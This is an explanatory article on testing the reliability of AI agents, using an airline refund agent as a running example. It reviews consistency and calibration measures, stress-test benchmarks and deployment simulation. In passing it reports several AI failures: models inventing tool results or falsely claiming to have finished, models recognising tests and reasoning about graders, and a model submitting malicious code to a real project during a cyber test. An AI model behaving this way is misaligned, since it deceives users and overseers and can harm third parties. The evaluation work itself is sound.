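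Ordinary variation between passes, of the kind Bjarnason and colleagues measured, also affects the ratio. A chance fall from 50% to 47% would give a robustness score of 0.94. A chance rise wouldn't make up for it, because the formula caps the score at 1.

The changes may make a task easier or harder than intended. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one rewording, the agent is told that the tower is in France and asked for the population of Paris, so it no longer has to work out the country or its capital.

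The fault test may be easier than it looks. The testing software makes 20% of tool calls fail, but in the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, it then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before passing an error to the agent. If their actual code works this way, only 10.5% of the faults reach the agent, or about 2% of all tool calls. An agent that makes ten calls would encounter a fault in roughly one run in five. This may partly explain why most models score close to 1 on this measure. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use.

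### Stated confidence

Three measures of predictability compare the agent's stated confidence with what happened. For calibration, the tester sorts tasks into ten groups by stated confidence, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. An agent that always reports 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time scores 0.65.

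Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An agent that states its confidence at random scores 0.5 on average.

The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent maximizes its expected score by reporting its true chance of success.

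Rabanser and colleagues compare two code-reviewing agents, one that always reports 70% confidence and another that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, they score as follows.

| | Always reports 70% | Reports 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The less calibrated agent is ideal for deciding which reviews to check, because a person who checks every review with a confidence of 30% will catch every mistake. The perfectly calibrated agent's confidence scores don't help with this decision.

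Calibration is also much easier to fix than discrimination. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate whether a proposed fix to a program would work. For one model, they corrected the estimates afterwards with a simple formula fitted to the results, and the average gap between confidence and success fell to 0.01. But a correction that only rescales the estimates keeps them in the same order, so it doesn't improve discrimination. This is a good argument for publishing both figures, since a developer could quickly fix calibration without helping users spot failures.

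The Brier score partly depends on capability. An agent that reports 50% confidence every time scores 0.75 without knowing anything. An agent that always reports its own average success rate scores 0.75 if that average is 50% and 0.95 if it is 95%, even though it is no better at telling its successes from its failures in the second case.

A more practical weakness is that Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent for its confidence only after it has finished. By then the refund agent has paid, so someone who sees a low figure can try to recover the money but can't stop the payment. An airline that wants to send doubtful cases to staff needs an estimate before the agent acts, or software that holds the payment until the agent has given one. Rabanser and colleagues defend self-reports on the grounds that ordinary users of the leading models have no access to the models' internal probabilities, and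 that training a separate predictor takes labelled data. Those are fair reasons to ask the agent, but they don't explain why the paper waits until the agent has finished.

The evidence is mixed on when to ask an agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models for estimates before, during and after 100 programming tasks. Estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards. The scores for the three models were 0.62 against 0.58, 0.64 against 0.55 and 0.53 against 0.51, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Estimates made afterwards were far too high, averaging 73% for a model that succeeded 35% of the time. Confidence tended to fall during the tasks, but about as much on successful runs as on failed ones.

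*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for eight models controlling an agent in simulated homes. The models' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the task went on, although overconfidence remained common. One plausible explanation is that the household agent could see whether the key was on the table, whereas the agents judging software could read the code but not run it. If so, the refund agent's estimate after the task should be more useful when it can check the updated booking.

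Self-reported confidence can also be far too low. Nadgir and colleagues asked their agents for confidence after each task and got an average of 32%, though the agents had succeeded 93% of the time. The agents reported less confidence when more of their commands had failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. In their printed prompts, Rabanser and colleagues tell the agent to consider whether it met any errors, and such wording could encourage this mistake. Because the errors are this large in both directions, an airline can't assume that a correction worked out on one set of tasks will hold on another.

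### Rule-breaking and harm

The remaining two measures, compliance and the harm score, concern safety. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of its rules. In the airline tasks, those rules cover identity checks, unauthorised cancellations, wrong amounts, other customers' data, and exceptions that a customer obtains by pleading or threatening. This is the measure that would detect the skipped identity check.

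The harm score covers only the tasks in which the agent broke a rule. A language model acting as judge reads the record of the run and rates how serious each problem was. The worst problem in the task gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the harm score is 1 minus the average weight. The combined safety score is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

or 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity.

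Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average. They argue that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% should not get a high score just because the harm is rare. They treat safety as a requirement, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing it.

That is sensible, but Rabanser and colleagues' own safety score has the same fault. An agent that irreversibly deletes records in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that makes a minor error in 4% of tasks. To tell them apart, the airline has to look at the number of severe violations, which the paper also reports.

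Even estimating that number takes far more runs than the test provides. Running each of the 26 airline tasks five times gives 130 runs. If none has a severe violation, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 2.3%. Even that assumes the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same task are not. At 1,000 requests a day, a rate of 2% would mean 20 severe violations daily.

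The judge is another source of uncertainty. Its instructions describe a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity and give the exposure of personal data as an example. But the conversion into weights counts the same rating as medium, so a leak of customer data may get a weight of 0.5. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objects more broadly that nobody has established how reliably the judge assesses harm.

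### Combining the measures into one score

Rabanser and colleagues do calculate an overall score. For consistency, they average the two trajectory measures, then average that result with outcome and resource consistency. For robustness, they average the three kinds, and for predictability they use only the Brier score. The overall score is the average of these three results, which gives the twelve measures the following weights.

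| Measure | A score of 1 means | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Each task always succeeds or always fails | 11% |
| Trajectory consistency, distribution | Every run uses the same mix of actions | 6% |
| Trajectory consistency, sequence | Every run uses the same order of actions | 6% |
| Resource consistency | Every run costs the same | 11% |
| Fault robustness | Tool failures cause no loss of accuracy | 11% |
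| Environment robustness | New data formats cause no loss of accuracy | 11% |
| Prompt robustness | Rewording causes no loss of accuracy | 11% |
| Brier score | Full confidence in every success and none in any failure | 33% |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | Only through the Brier score |
| Discrimination | Every success has higher confidence than any failure | Only through the Brier score |
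| Compliance | The agent breaks no rules | None |
| Harm score | The agent breaks no rules, or does no harm when it does | None |

A third of the overall score therefore depends on a number that the agent writes after finishing the job. Outcome consistency, which the airline probably cares about more, counts for only a ninth. The steady agent scores 1 for outcome consistency and the variable agent scores 0.36, but if they were equal in everything else, their overall scores would differ by only 0.07.

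The weights used to combine the scores can also decide which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent scores 0.90 for consistency, 0.70 for predictability and 0.80 for robustness, and another scores 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90. With equal weights, the second agent is slightly ahead, at 0.82 to 0.80. If consistency counts double, the first agent leads by 0.83 to 0.76.

Rabanser and colleagues present equal weighting as a default and advise users to look at the measures that matter for their purposes. The PREreview reviewer wanted more guidance, such as a table of suggested weights for different uses, based on whether actions are reversible and whether a human is watching. The reviewer also asked whether some of the measures rise and fall together, in which case the average would count one strength twice. Both criticisms apply much more to the overall score than to the twelve separate measures.

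The choice of measures is also open to dispute. Rabanser and colleagues settled their list before they ran the experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence it, and they invite others to propose alternatives. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes different statistics for the consistency of outputs and trajectories when testers reword a task without changing its meaning. Raj, Krishna and colleagues also separate an agent's core capability from how robustly it carries out a task, so the two groups differ on how to measure the properties, not on whether to separate them.

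### Tasks where variety is useful

The main objection of principle is that a higher score isn't always better. A writing assistant that told one story over and over would be useless. An agent that knows several ways to do a job may cope better when one is blocked. Variety also helps during training, because an agent that always repeats its first successful method can't discover a better one.

Rabanser and colleagues accept all of this, but reply that the measures describe behaviour and that users can reweight or leave out any that conflict with their aims. For instance, they suggest that trajectory consistency could serve as a diagnostic where flexibility is valuable. More speculatively, they imagine agents that try many strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan once in use.

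The objection is strong against trajectory consistency but much weaker against outcome consistency, which depends only on whether each run succeeds. A brainstorming tool that gives ten good and different ideas on every run has perfect outcome consistency if the test counts any good set of ideas as a success. Its users want the ideas to vary, but they don't want half the sessions to produce nothing useful. An airline might be glad for its agent to find different replacement flights for different customers, as long as the agent always gets their consent before booking.

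If the right weights for a refund agent differ from those for a writing assistant, no single ranking by overall score can serve both buyers. An airline would do better to set a minimum for each measure that matters to it, such as outcome consistency and compliance, and reject any agent that falls below one of them, however good its average.

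## The case for stress tests in built simulations

Minimum scores protect the airline only if the test includes conditions that would push a weak agent below them, and ordinary requests rarely create those conditions. Suppose the airline gets 1,000 refund requests a day and the payment tool times out on 1 refund in 2,000. Collecting a hundred timeouts would take about 200 days, and any mistakes the agent made would affect real customers. In a simulation, a tester can produce a hundred timeouts in an afternoon.

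The tester also knows the right outcome, because they wrote the case, and can run the same request with and without the fault. Live traffic offers neither advantage. An airline's records may show that the agent did badly on a day when the tools were slow, but customers may also have made harder requests that day.

### How to build an airline in software

Much of the work on stress tests borrows its design from τ-bench, the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues. Its simulated airline has five parts:

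1. A database of 500 invented customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations.
2. Thirteen tools, each a short program. Six of them change the database, for example by cancelling a flight, and the other seven do not.
3. A policy document, which the agent receives in its instructions.
4. A simulated user, which is a language model that plays the customer by following instructions the agent can't see.
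5. An end-state check on the final database.

The tools enforce some of the airline's rules. If the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as how many bags a customer has to pay for, because human staff can get that wrong too.

In one task, the simulated user has instructions to play a customer who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles and will accept cancelling and rebooking if a change is impossible. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, and the policy does not allow changes to those. But the customer booked it less than 24 hours ago, so the agent may cancel it. The agent explains this and offers to cancel and rebook. The customer chooses only to cancel, and the agent cancels the ticket. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool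 calls, and ends the conversation when it has nothing more to ask.

Writing the hidden instructions is the hard part, because they must allow only one correct outcome. If they don't specify which card the customer prefers, the simulated user may choose different cards on different runs, and an agent can fail the check despite doing everything right. Yao and colleagues drafted each task, ran an agent on it, and revised the instructions wherever the record showed an ambiguity. They also ran each of their shop tasks more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never passed.

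Removing the policy document cut GPT-4o's success rate on the airline tasks from 33% to 11%, so those tasks measure whether an agent follows unfamiliar rules. On the online shop tasks, the rate fell only from 61% to 57%, probably because common sense covers most of a shop's rules.

The tools have to be sealed off from real systems because a stress test deliberately and repeatedly provokes mistakes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of several models with internet access on and misuse filters off, and Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The developer rejected the code, and AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

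### Harder simulations and recent scores

τ²-bench, a 2025 successor to τ-bench, added a telecoms company and gave the simulated customer tools as well. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) moved the setting to a car's voice assistant with 58 tools and 19 rules. It checks the state of the car after every reply, not just at the end. An agent that opens the wrong window and then closes it would pass an end-state check, but fails here because the movement could distract the driver. Code checks 12 of the rules, and a language model checks the other 7. An airline test built this way could catch an agent that changes a booking without the customer's consent, which τ-bench's check would miss.

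Scores on undisturbed tasks have risen a lot. In 2024, GPT-4o passed 35% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In February 2026, *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported pass rates of 81% for GPT-5.2 and 87% for Qwen3-Max on a quarter of the τ²-bench tasks. These higher scores are a reason to run stress tests, because undisturbed tasks leave little room to tell strong agents apart.

CAR-bench is harder. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best average among the reference models on the leaderboard, but it passed all three runs on only 58% of tasks.

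### Rewording a request without changing the answer

A tester who wants to know whether wording matters needs many versions of each request, and working out the correct result for each would be slow. Software testers faced this problem decades ago and devised metamorphic testing, which checks how two results relate instead of whether each is right. A programmer may not know the sine of 37 degrees, but it must equal the sine of 143 degrees, so a program that gives different values for the two has a bug.

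*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) adapted this to agents. An action metamorphic relation pairs a change to the request with a relation that should hold between the final states after the original and changed requests. Usually the states should be equal. For example, "Can I get a refund for order 12345?" and "I'd like my money back for 12345" should both leave one refund in the database, even if the agent words its replies differently or uses its tools in another order. But if the customer asks for refunds on two tickets instead of one, the database should show two refunds.

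Gupta's changes include using synonyms, paraphrasing, reordering the customer's conditions, and reformatting dates. Some add a distractor (true but irrelevant information), such as a story about a lost suitcase. Others have the customer correct themselves partway through ("order 12354, sorry, 12345").

Rewording a task can easily change the right answer by accident. For example, "tomorrow" means the same as "15 January" only if the agent can find out today's date. An agent can also satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong, for example by wrongly denying both versions of the refund request. Gupta therefore also checks each final state against the task's goal.

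### Breaking the tools on purpose

Fault injection happens at the moment when the agent calls a tool. Software intercepts the call and returns an error or damaged data in place of the normal result. The practice comes from chaos engineering, in which Netflix's engineers deliberately broke parts of their own live service to see whether the rest would keep working. Gupta's faults would look like this to the refund agent:

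| Fault | What the refund agent receives |
|---|---|
| Timeout | No answer within the time limit |
| Rate limit | A refusal because of too many recent calls |
| Partial response | An order record that breaks off before the ticket price |
| Changed data format | A field named "amt_paid" that used to be "amount" |
| Stale data | Yesterday's copy of the order |
| Empty response | No order at all |

Gupta's software decides at random which calls fail. This resembles real life, but one agent may meet a fault at a critical step and another at a step that hardly matters. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, choose the faulty step in advance and give every model the same false response. If several tools could do the job, the fault goes to whichever one the agent tries first, so no agent can avoid it by luck. That makes comparisons between models fairer.

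Wang and colleagues had a language model write the disturbances, and tuned its instructions so that the disturbances would lower the score of one strong model, o3, as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. This is closer to an attacker's search for the most damaging request than to a sample of ordinary problems, so the results probably overstate how often ordinary customers would encounter a failure.

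### A refund that times out

Suppose the refund agent has verified a caller, looked up the order and found that the policy allows a $300 refund. It calls the payment tool, and the tester makes the request time out. The agent can't tell from the error whether the refund went through.

Graceful responses include:

- looking up the order's payment history, and paying only if the refund isn't there
- repeating the call with the same reference number, if the payment system rejects duplicates
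- telling the customer that the refund is unconfirmed, and passing the case to a human with a note of what happened.

Ungraceful responses include:

- paying again at once, which may refund $600
- telling the customer that the refund has gone through, or that it has failed, without checking
- issuing a travel voucher instead without the customer's consent
- repeating the call until the run reaches its step limit.

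An end-state check gets some of these wrong. If the first payment went through, an agent that reports success without checking will pass. If it didn't, an agent that hands the case to a human will fail, because the database shows no refund. The tester has to accept a second correct end state, such as an open case in the supervisor's queue, and also check what the agent told the customer.

The tester must also decide whether the payment takes effect before the timeout. In Gupta's pseudocode, a timeout replaces the tool call, so the action never happens and retrying is always safe. That design can't expose an agent that refunds customers twice, and it even rewards the habit of retrying that leads to double refunds.

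### ReliabilityBench, an early combined test

Gupta's benchmark, published in January 2026, was an early attempt to combine repetition, rewording and faults in one measurement. It defines a "reliability surface":

R(k, ε, λ) = average pass^k over all tasks, at rewording level ε and fault level λ

At ε = 0.1, the requests contain light changes such as synonyms, and at ε = 0.2 they also contain distractors and corrections. At λ = 0.2, about one tool call in six fails. So R(2, 0.1, 0.2) is the chance that an agent succeeds on both of two runs when the requests have light changes and about a sixth of the tool calls fail.

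The 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two scaffolds. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion also has it write a critique of its errors before it tries again. Gupta ran each combination twice per task under each condition. A further experiment isolated single types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280 runs.

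With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. Each figure covers 160 runs, so failures rose from 5 to 19. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much and did about equally well.

ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta suggests that a simple retry works better than reflection. This may be true, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two scaffolds were equally good. The evidence for a difference between fault types is weaker still. Agents passed 79 of 80 runs (98.75%) when the only faults were timeouts and 75 of 80 (93.75%) when the only faults were rate limits.

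Some of the published percentages are also hard to reconcile with the design. For example, Gupta reports that ReAct passed 87.5% of travel runs without faults. Five travel tasks, run twice at each of three rewording levels, make 30 runs, and 87.5% of 30 is not a whole number.

Gupta tested only two fault levels and ran each condition at most twice, so the surface has only six measured points, all at a single value of k. Newer models had already replaced the two that Gupta tested. ReliabilityBench is more useful as a design for testers to copy than as evidence about current agents.

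### AgentPerturb and the sources of bad information

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, published in October, provide much more recent evidence. They alter the information an agent works from and leave the tools themselves intact. They alter four sources: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the descriptions of the tools. For each source they remove something, add something irrelevant or make something false, which gives twelve kinds of change. For the refund agent these might be:

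| Source | Missing | Irrelevant | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | No order number | A long story about a lost suitcase | A misspelt surname |
| Procedure | No mention of who approves large refunds | An obsolete policy beside the current one | "Pay, then verify the caller" |
| Earlier conversation | No record that the customer refused a voucher | Notes from another customer's case | The complaint attached to the wrong flight |
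| Tool description | A required field left out | An invented tool for issuing vouchers | "Order lookup covers domestic flights only" |

A language model chooses a suitable change for each task and writes it. If information is missing, a simulated user supplies it when the agent asks. A second model checks that the edit altered only one source, that the goal is the same, that the correct answer can still be reached, and that the task still runs. A task that fails any check goes back for another attempt.

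These checks are stricter than an instruction to paraphrase, but a language model makes most of the judgements, and nobody had to solve the altered task to show that it could be solved. The model that chose the changes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also one of the ten models tested. It lost only 4.4% on one of the two benchmarks, but it lost 24.7% on the other, which was close to the average.

Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents tests professional work in banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon tests long jobs in ordinary software and scores each one only as a pass or a fail. Each model attempted every original task once and every altered version once, for 300 altered runs per benchmark.

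All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks on both benchmarks. The ten-model average fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. Some individual results on APEX-Agents were:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% |
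| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% |

The model with the best score on the original tasks therefore lost the most, and a buyer who looked only at that score would have chosen badly. But small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5 fell from 32.0 to 28.3 on Toolathlon, which is less than one task out of 25. Each model attempted the original tasks only once, so some of its loss may be ordinary variation between runs. However, all ten models scored lower on both benchmarks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

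The most damaging change depended on the kind of work. Among the five models with detailed results, changes to the procedure did the most harm on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change. An airline therefore can't assume that the most damaging changes in somebody else's test will also be the most damaging for refunds.

Altered information can also increase the number of tokens an agent uses to succeed. Xu and colleagues found that one model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73% more tokens on average in its successful runs on altered tasks, and achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens. The median number of tokens hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the higher average. An airline that based its budget on the typical run would therefore budget too little.

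Giving the same model a false tool description lowered its success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding an invented one lowered it by about 5. According to one false description, a tool for reading text files could open only certain types of file. A missing tool soon produces an error, but a tool with a false description still works, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. The comparison is rough because each figure comes from only about 20 runs and the tasks differ.

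Xu and colleagues also read the full records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt. In the last, it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The agent never raised the possibility that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final answer.

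In one of those tasks, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The correct method was to subtract the deal's price multiple, 4.5, from the buyer's own multiple, 17.1, and multiply the difference by the target's earnings of $466 million, which gives about $5,872 million. The altered notes left out the buyer's multiple, which still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings. It multiplied 4.5 by $466 million and reported the price of the acquisition, $2,097 million, instead of the value it adds.

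The audit illustrates how such failures happen, but it can't establish how common they are, because it covers one model and leaves out every run in which the agent noticed a problem and recovered. Only ten of the failures come from APEX-Agents, where this model's average fell by 41 points. Ten failures in 300 runs could account for at most 3.3 of those points, so most of the drop remains unexplained.

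### Whether agents ask, decline or stop

Most of these tests keep the task solvable. To find out whether an agent will admit it can't do a task, a tester has to make the task impossible. Kirmayr and colleagues do this by removing a tool, one of a tool's settings or the data it returns. If a driver asks for a route to Paris and the route finder is missing, the agent passes only if it acknowledges it can't help.

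Other tasks in CAR-bench are ambiguous. For example, the driver may ask for a route to Paris when there are several. The agent must first check for information that settles the choice, such as a stored preference for fast routes, and ask the driver only if it finds none. An unnecessary question counts as a failure. Without that rule, an agent could score well by asking about everything, just as a refund agent could avoid mistakes by sending every case to a supervisor.

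CAR-bench's leaderboard lists the share of tasks that each reference model passed on all three runs:

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Impossible tasks | Ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly the best at completing ordinary tasks but was worse than GPT-5 at reporting that a task was impossible. Kirmayr and colleagues found that models tend to favor satisfying the user over following the rules, which leads them to act too early or invent results.

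The CAR-bench website overstates one of these findings. It says that the best model "hallucinates 40% of the time" when a tool or fact is missing, because the model passed 60% of such tasks on all three runs. The other 40% includes tasks that the model failed only once, so the share of failed runs could be anywhere from 13% to 40%. Some of those runs may also have failed for other reasons, such as a broken rule.

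Software that checks an agent's work can catch some of its mistakes. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 with a layer of checks on its drafts before they reach the driver. On 30 hidden tasks, the agent solved 80% at least once in three runs, against 67% for the organisers' baseline. It solved 53% on all three runs, against 50% for the baseline, a difference of one task. It passed 70% of the impossible tasks on every run but only 40% of the ambiguous ones. Even with the checks, the model wrote a different draft each time, so its results remained inconsistent.

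Zhu and colleagues test whether an agent retries, finds another route or stops, depending on what the fault calls for. Some of their faults are explicit, such as an error message, and others are implicit, such as a stock count below zero in an otherwise normal reply. Some disappear when the agent tries again and others are permanent. If a tool fails for good and nothing can replace it, the agent succeeds by stopping. Nine models, with a warning in their instructions that tools might fail, recovered from the following shares of faults on average:

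| | Disappears on retry | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible but wrong data | 28% | 18% |

Agents usually cope with faults that produce an error and then go away. These faults are also the easiest to inject, which may be why most models scored close to 1 on Rabanser and colleagues' fault test, and why Gupta's agents passed nearly every run with timeouts. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the refund agent will notice when its copy of the order is out of date.

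On tasks with an explicit, temporary fault, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate from 49% to 76%, about the same as on tasks with no fault. On tasks with wrong data that a retry would have corrected, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 7% to 43%, still well below its 71% on tasks without faults. Stress tests are useful partly because they reveal weaknesses like these that a developer can reduce by adding a paragraph to the agent's instructions.

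Wang and colleagues also found that problems with tools do more harm than problems with users. GPT-5.2's score on τ²-bench fell from 81% to 72% when the simulated customer was confusing and to 61% when the tools were faulty. Across 24 models and several benchmarks, accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Among the customer problems, contradictory instructions did the most harm and vague ones did little, perhaps because a model can often guess what a vague customer means. A model can't guess what is in a database, which may be why tool problems do more harm.

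There is less evidence on escalation to a human. Gupta's customer-support tasks include a tool for escalating, and agents sometimes closed cases they should have escalated. Escalation may be the most important response for an airline, because it limits the damage from every other weakness.

### From a stress score to a failure rate

A stress test measures how often an agent fails when something goes wrong, but not how often things go wrong. Suppose the refund agent fails on 3% of ordinary requests and on 40% of those in which the payment tool times out. At 1,000 requests a day, the same stress score means about one extra failure every five or six days if timeouts affect 1 request in 2,000, and about seven extra failures a day if they affect 1 in 50.

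Xu and colleagues give all twelve kinds of change equal weight, so their average losses are not forecasts of what a company would lose in use. Gupta advises companies to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but none of the 1,280 runs took place in production, so they can't support that figure.

An airline can make a better estimate from its own records by counting how often each tool fails and how often customers leave out the order number, then multiplying each frequency by the failure rate from the matching stress test. The estimate still covers only the kinds of trouble that the simulation's designers thought to include.

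## The case for replaying real conversations with the new model

An airline that already runs a refund agent has records of problems that came up with real customers, so test designers don't have to invent them. Before switching to a new model, the airline could cut off each old conversation just after a customer's message and have the new model write the next reply. If the new model mishandles 30 replies in 10,000, the airline can expect a similar rate after the switch. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried this on ChatGPT, their company's product. They call the method deployment simulation.

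They see three faults in the usual tests. First, a list of test cases covers only the misbehaviour its writers thought of, so a new kind of misbehaviour in a new model may go unnoticed until release. Second, testers pick cases that are likely to cause failures, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how often it will fail in real use. Third, models can often detect that they are being tested.

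### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the refund agent's model notices that the customers are invented, perhaps because every order number is 12345, it might check every caller's identity in the test and skip the check in real use. Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, careless behaviour may result from a model's mistaken belief that it is in a toy environment. Evaluation awareness probably matters less for plain errors, since a model that misreads dates will misread them in a test too.

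Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also had software search GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Finally, they searched for any reasoning about graders or oversight, which they call metagaming.

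| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests, 0% of others |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

GPT-5.2 seems to have identified tests mainly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

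The classification figures show that the model can recognise a test when asked, but they don't show whether it notices while working. On the software problems of SWE-Bench, the copy classified every run as a test, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned graders or oversight in only 29% of runs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that many of the company's older tests also use real conversations and so avoid the problem of being recognised as tests.

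### From old conversations to a forecast

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Sample openings. The testers choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Regenerate the reply. The new model writes the next reply to each opening, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
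3. Audit the replies. Software searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the testers' list.
4. Freeze the graders and forecast. A grader is a language model with fixed instructions for spotting one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. Check the forecast. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model.

The last step makes the developer unusually accountable, because they commit to a number that can turn out wrong. But an accurate forecast shows only that the testers predicted how often the grader would flag something. If the grader misses half of all invented tool results both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate.

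### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal identifiers removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. An airline's agent would normally reach the model through such software.

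They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful replies, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, and several are also reliability failures, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, inventing a tool's result, or presenting uncertain information as certain.

They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first was OpenAI's existing test, which covers nine of the harmful-content categories and uses difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The second was to assume each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

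Deployment simulation's most favourable result was in predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 harmful-content rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where the prompts drew no bad replies from any model and so could not show a change. Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation got the direction right for 84% of large changes. It had no advantage over the difficult prompts on smaller changes. In the 14 remaining harmful-content cases that Williams and colleagues list, it was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9.

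The 92% covers only rates that turned out to change a lot, and nobody knows before release which those will be. The chance that a developer's forecast of a large change will come true is lower but still good. Going by the published rates, deployment simulation forecast 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 in the harmful-content categories, and 10 went in the forecast direction.

Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases), measured on the logarithms of the rates. This is limited evidence that the forecasts are good, because the kinds of misbehaviour that are common in one release tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error was about a factor of 1.5 for both.

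### Where the forecasts failed

These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
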